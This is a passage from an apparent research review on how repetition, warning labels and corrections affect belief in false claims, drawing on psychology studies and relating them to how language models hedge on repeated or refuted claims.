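Pennycook and colleagues conclude that labels are not an effective solution, because people who saw the labels still rated familiar fake headlines higher than new ones. But labeled headlines that people had seen before scored 1.71, about the same as the 1.69 for new headlines in the group that saw no labels, so the label roughly canceled the effect of one exposure. Labels also reduced people's willingness to share fake headlines from 35% to 24%.

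The labels also seem to have made people somewhat more suspicious of new, unlabeled fake headlines. Real headlines were rated 2.67 in both groups. Across all new headlines, real and fake, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. If the effect is real, warnings about some falsehoods might help people doubt others that nobody has refuted.

"Disputed" is a mild warning, and stronger ones can work better. Ye and colleagues compared studies by whether people got a sign, when they first encountered a statement, that it was true or false. Without any sign, the illusory truth effect was 0.43. With a sign that the statement was true, it was 0.70. With a sign that the statement was false, it was −0.18, so people rated repeated statements as slightly less true than new ones.

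The kind of sign seemed to matter. Wording such as "it is unlikely that" reduced the effect by 0.57, attribution to an unreliable source reduced it by 0.73, and feedback after all the statements reduced it by 1.12. Simple labels made no reliable difference (0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.38). The ranking is tentative because the results for labels rest on only five effect sizes and those for cautious wording on seven. Still, the result for cautious wording suggests that a caveat in the sentence itself can stop repetition from making a claim more believable.

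An older experiment conflicts with the finding about sources. Begg and colleagues (1992) told participants that all the statements from men were true and all those from women were false, or the reverse. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people later accepted statements from the "false" source more often than new ones. Forgetting may explain the difference, because a warning about a source can help only if the reader remembers who made the claim.

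In Ye and colleagues' analysis, general warnings that some statements may be false did not significantly reduce the effect of repetition on belief. When people were asked to judge each statement's truth as they first read it, the effect was 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* found the same for news headlines. However, some studies suggest that this protection wears off after about two days.

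### Corrections, backfire and continued influence

If people forget a warning sooner than they forget the claim, a refutation could make them more likely to believe the claim. Skurnik, Yoon and colleagues found this among older adults in *How Warnings about False Claims Become Recommendations* (2005). They told participants either once or three times that a claim was false. At first, the extra warnings helped older adults remember that the claim was false. Three days later, the claim still felt familiar but they no longer remembered why, and the extra warnings had made them more likely to remember it as true.

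When a correction makes people more confident in a myth by repeating it, psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect. If the effect were common, frequent refutation would make people more confident in myths, and fact-checkers would often do better to stay silent.

Later studies have mostly failed to find a backfire effect. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017) had people rate their belief in facts and myths, confirmed the facts and corrected the myths, and asked again up to three weeks later. Belief in the myths fell after the correction and then rose again, especially among people over 65, but stayed below its original level. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020), Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer reviewed the literature and found widespread failures to replicate the effect.

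A correction can reduce belief in a false rumor without removing all of the rumor's influence, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Suppose that people who have never heard a rumor give it a 20% chance of being true, people who have heard it give it 60%, and people who have heard both the rumor and a correction give it 35%. The correction worked, because 35% is well below 60%, but the rumor still has some influence, because 35% is above 20%. The correction would have backfired only if belief had risen above 60%.

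Pantazi and colleagues cite several experiments in which people based judgments on information after the researchers had told them it was false. Familiarity is probably one reason, a finding that the survey *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* attributes to Swire and colleagues, whose corrections had to repeat the myths. People could also keep using a false explanation because the correction gives them nothing to replace it with.

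In some eyewitness experiments, people see an event, read a misleading account of it, and then answer questions about what they saw. The psychologist Hartmut Blank and a colleague combined 25 studies in which people learned afterward that the account contained errors. On average, these warnings cut the influence of the false details to less than half of what it was without a warning. Memory of a recent event isn't the same as belief in a public claim, but the pattern is similar in that a warning greatly reduces the influence of false information without eliminating it.

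### Repeated assertions and repeated refutations

Repeated assertion can raise belief in a claim, and repeated refutation can raise doubt about it, but a person or a model could be sensitive to one and not the other. The illusory truth effect is evidence about assertions, so it corresponds to the number of assertions (A) in the regression for models' hedges, while the refutation hypothesis is about the number of refutations (R).

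Experiments on correction show that people usually believe a claim less after somebody refutes it. Most of these experiments compare one correction with none, so they provide much less evidence about whether ten refutations create more doubt than one. Skurnik and colleagues did vary the number of warnings, and found that the effect on older adults reversed within three days.

Studies of language models have drawn on research into both repetition and correction. Van de Sande and colleagues' comparison with the illusory truth effect is about how often people make a claim. Raza and colleagues took from psychology the idea of labeling falsehoods, which is a form of refutation. Results about repetition are weak evidence about refutation, and vice versa.

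The two effects are hard to separate in people because most refutations repeat the claim, which makes it more familiar while also giving a reason to doubt it. Familiarity doesn't always favor a claim. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* found that repetition made information seem truer but also more fake. The study attributes this to people's experience of their surroundings rather than a general good feeling about whatever is easy to process. Someone who often sees familiar stories exposed as fake could reasonably learn to treat familiarity as a warning.

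A psychologist could use invented claims to measure how familiarity and remembered refutations each affect belief. Each participant would read some claims as plain assertions and others only in refutations, with each claim appearing either once or nine times. A week later, participants would rate how much they believed these claims and some new ones. If only familiarity mattered, nine refutations would raise belief as much as nine assertions. If people also remembered the refutations, belief should be lower after nine refutations than after one. Ratings of the new claims, some plausible and some absurd, would measure how much people doubt a falsehood before anyone has asserted or refuted it.
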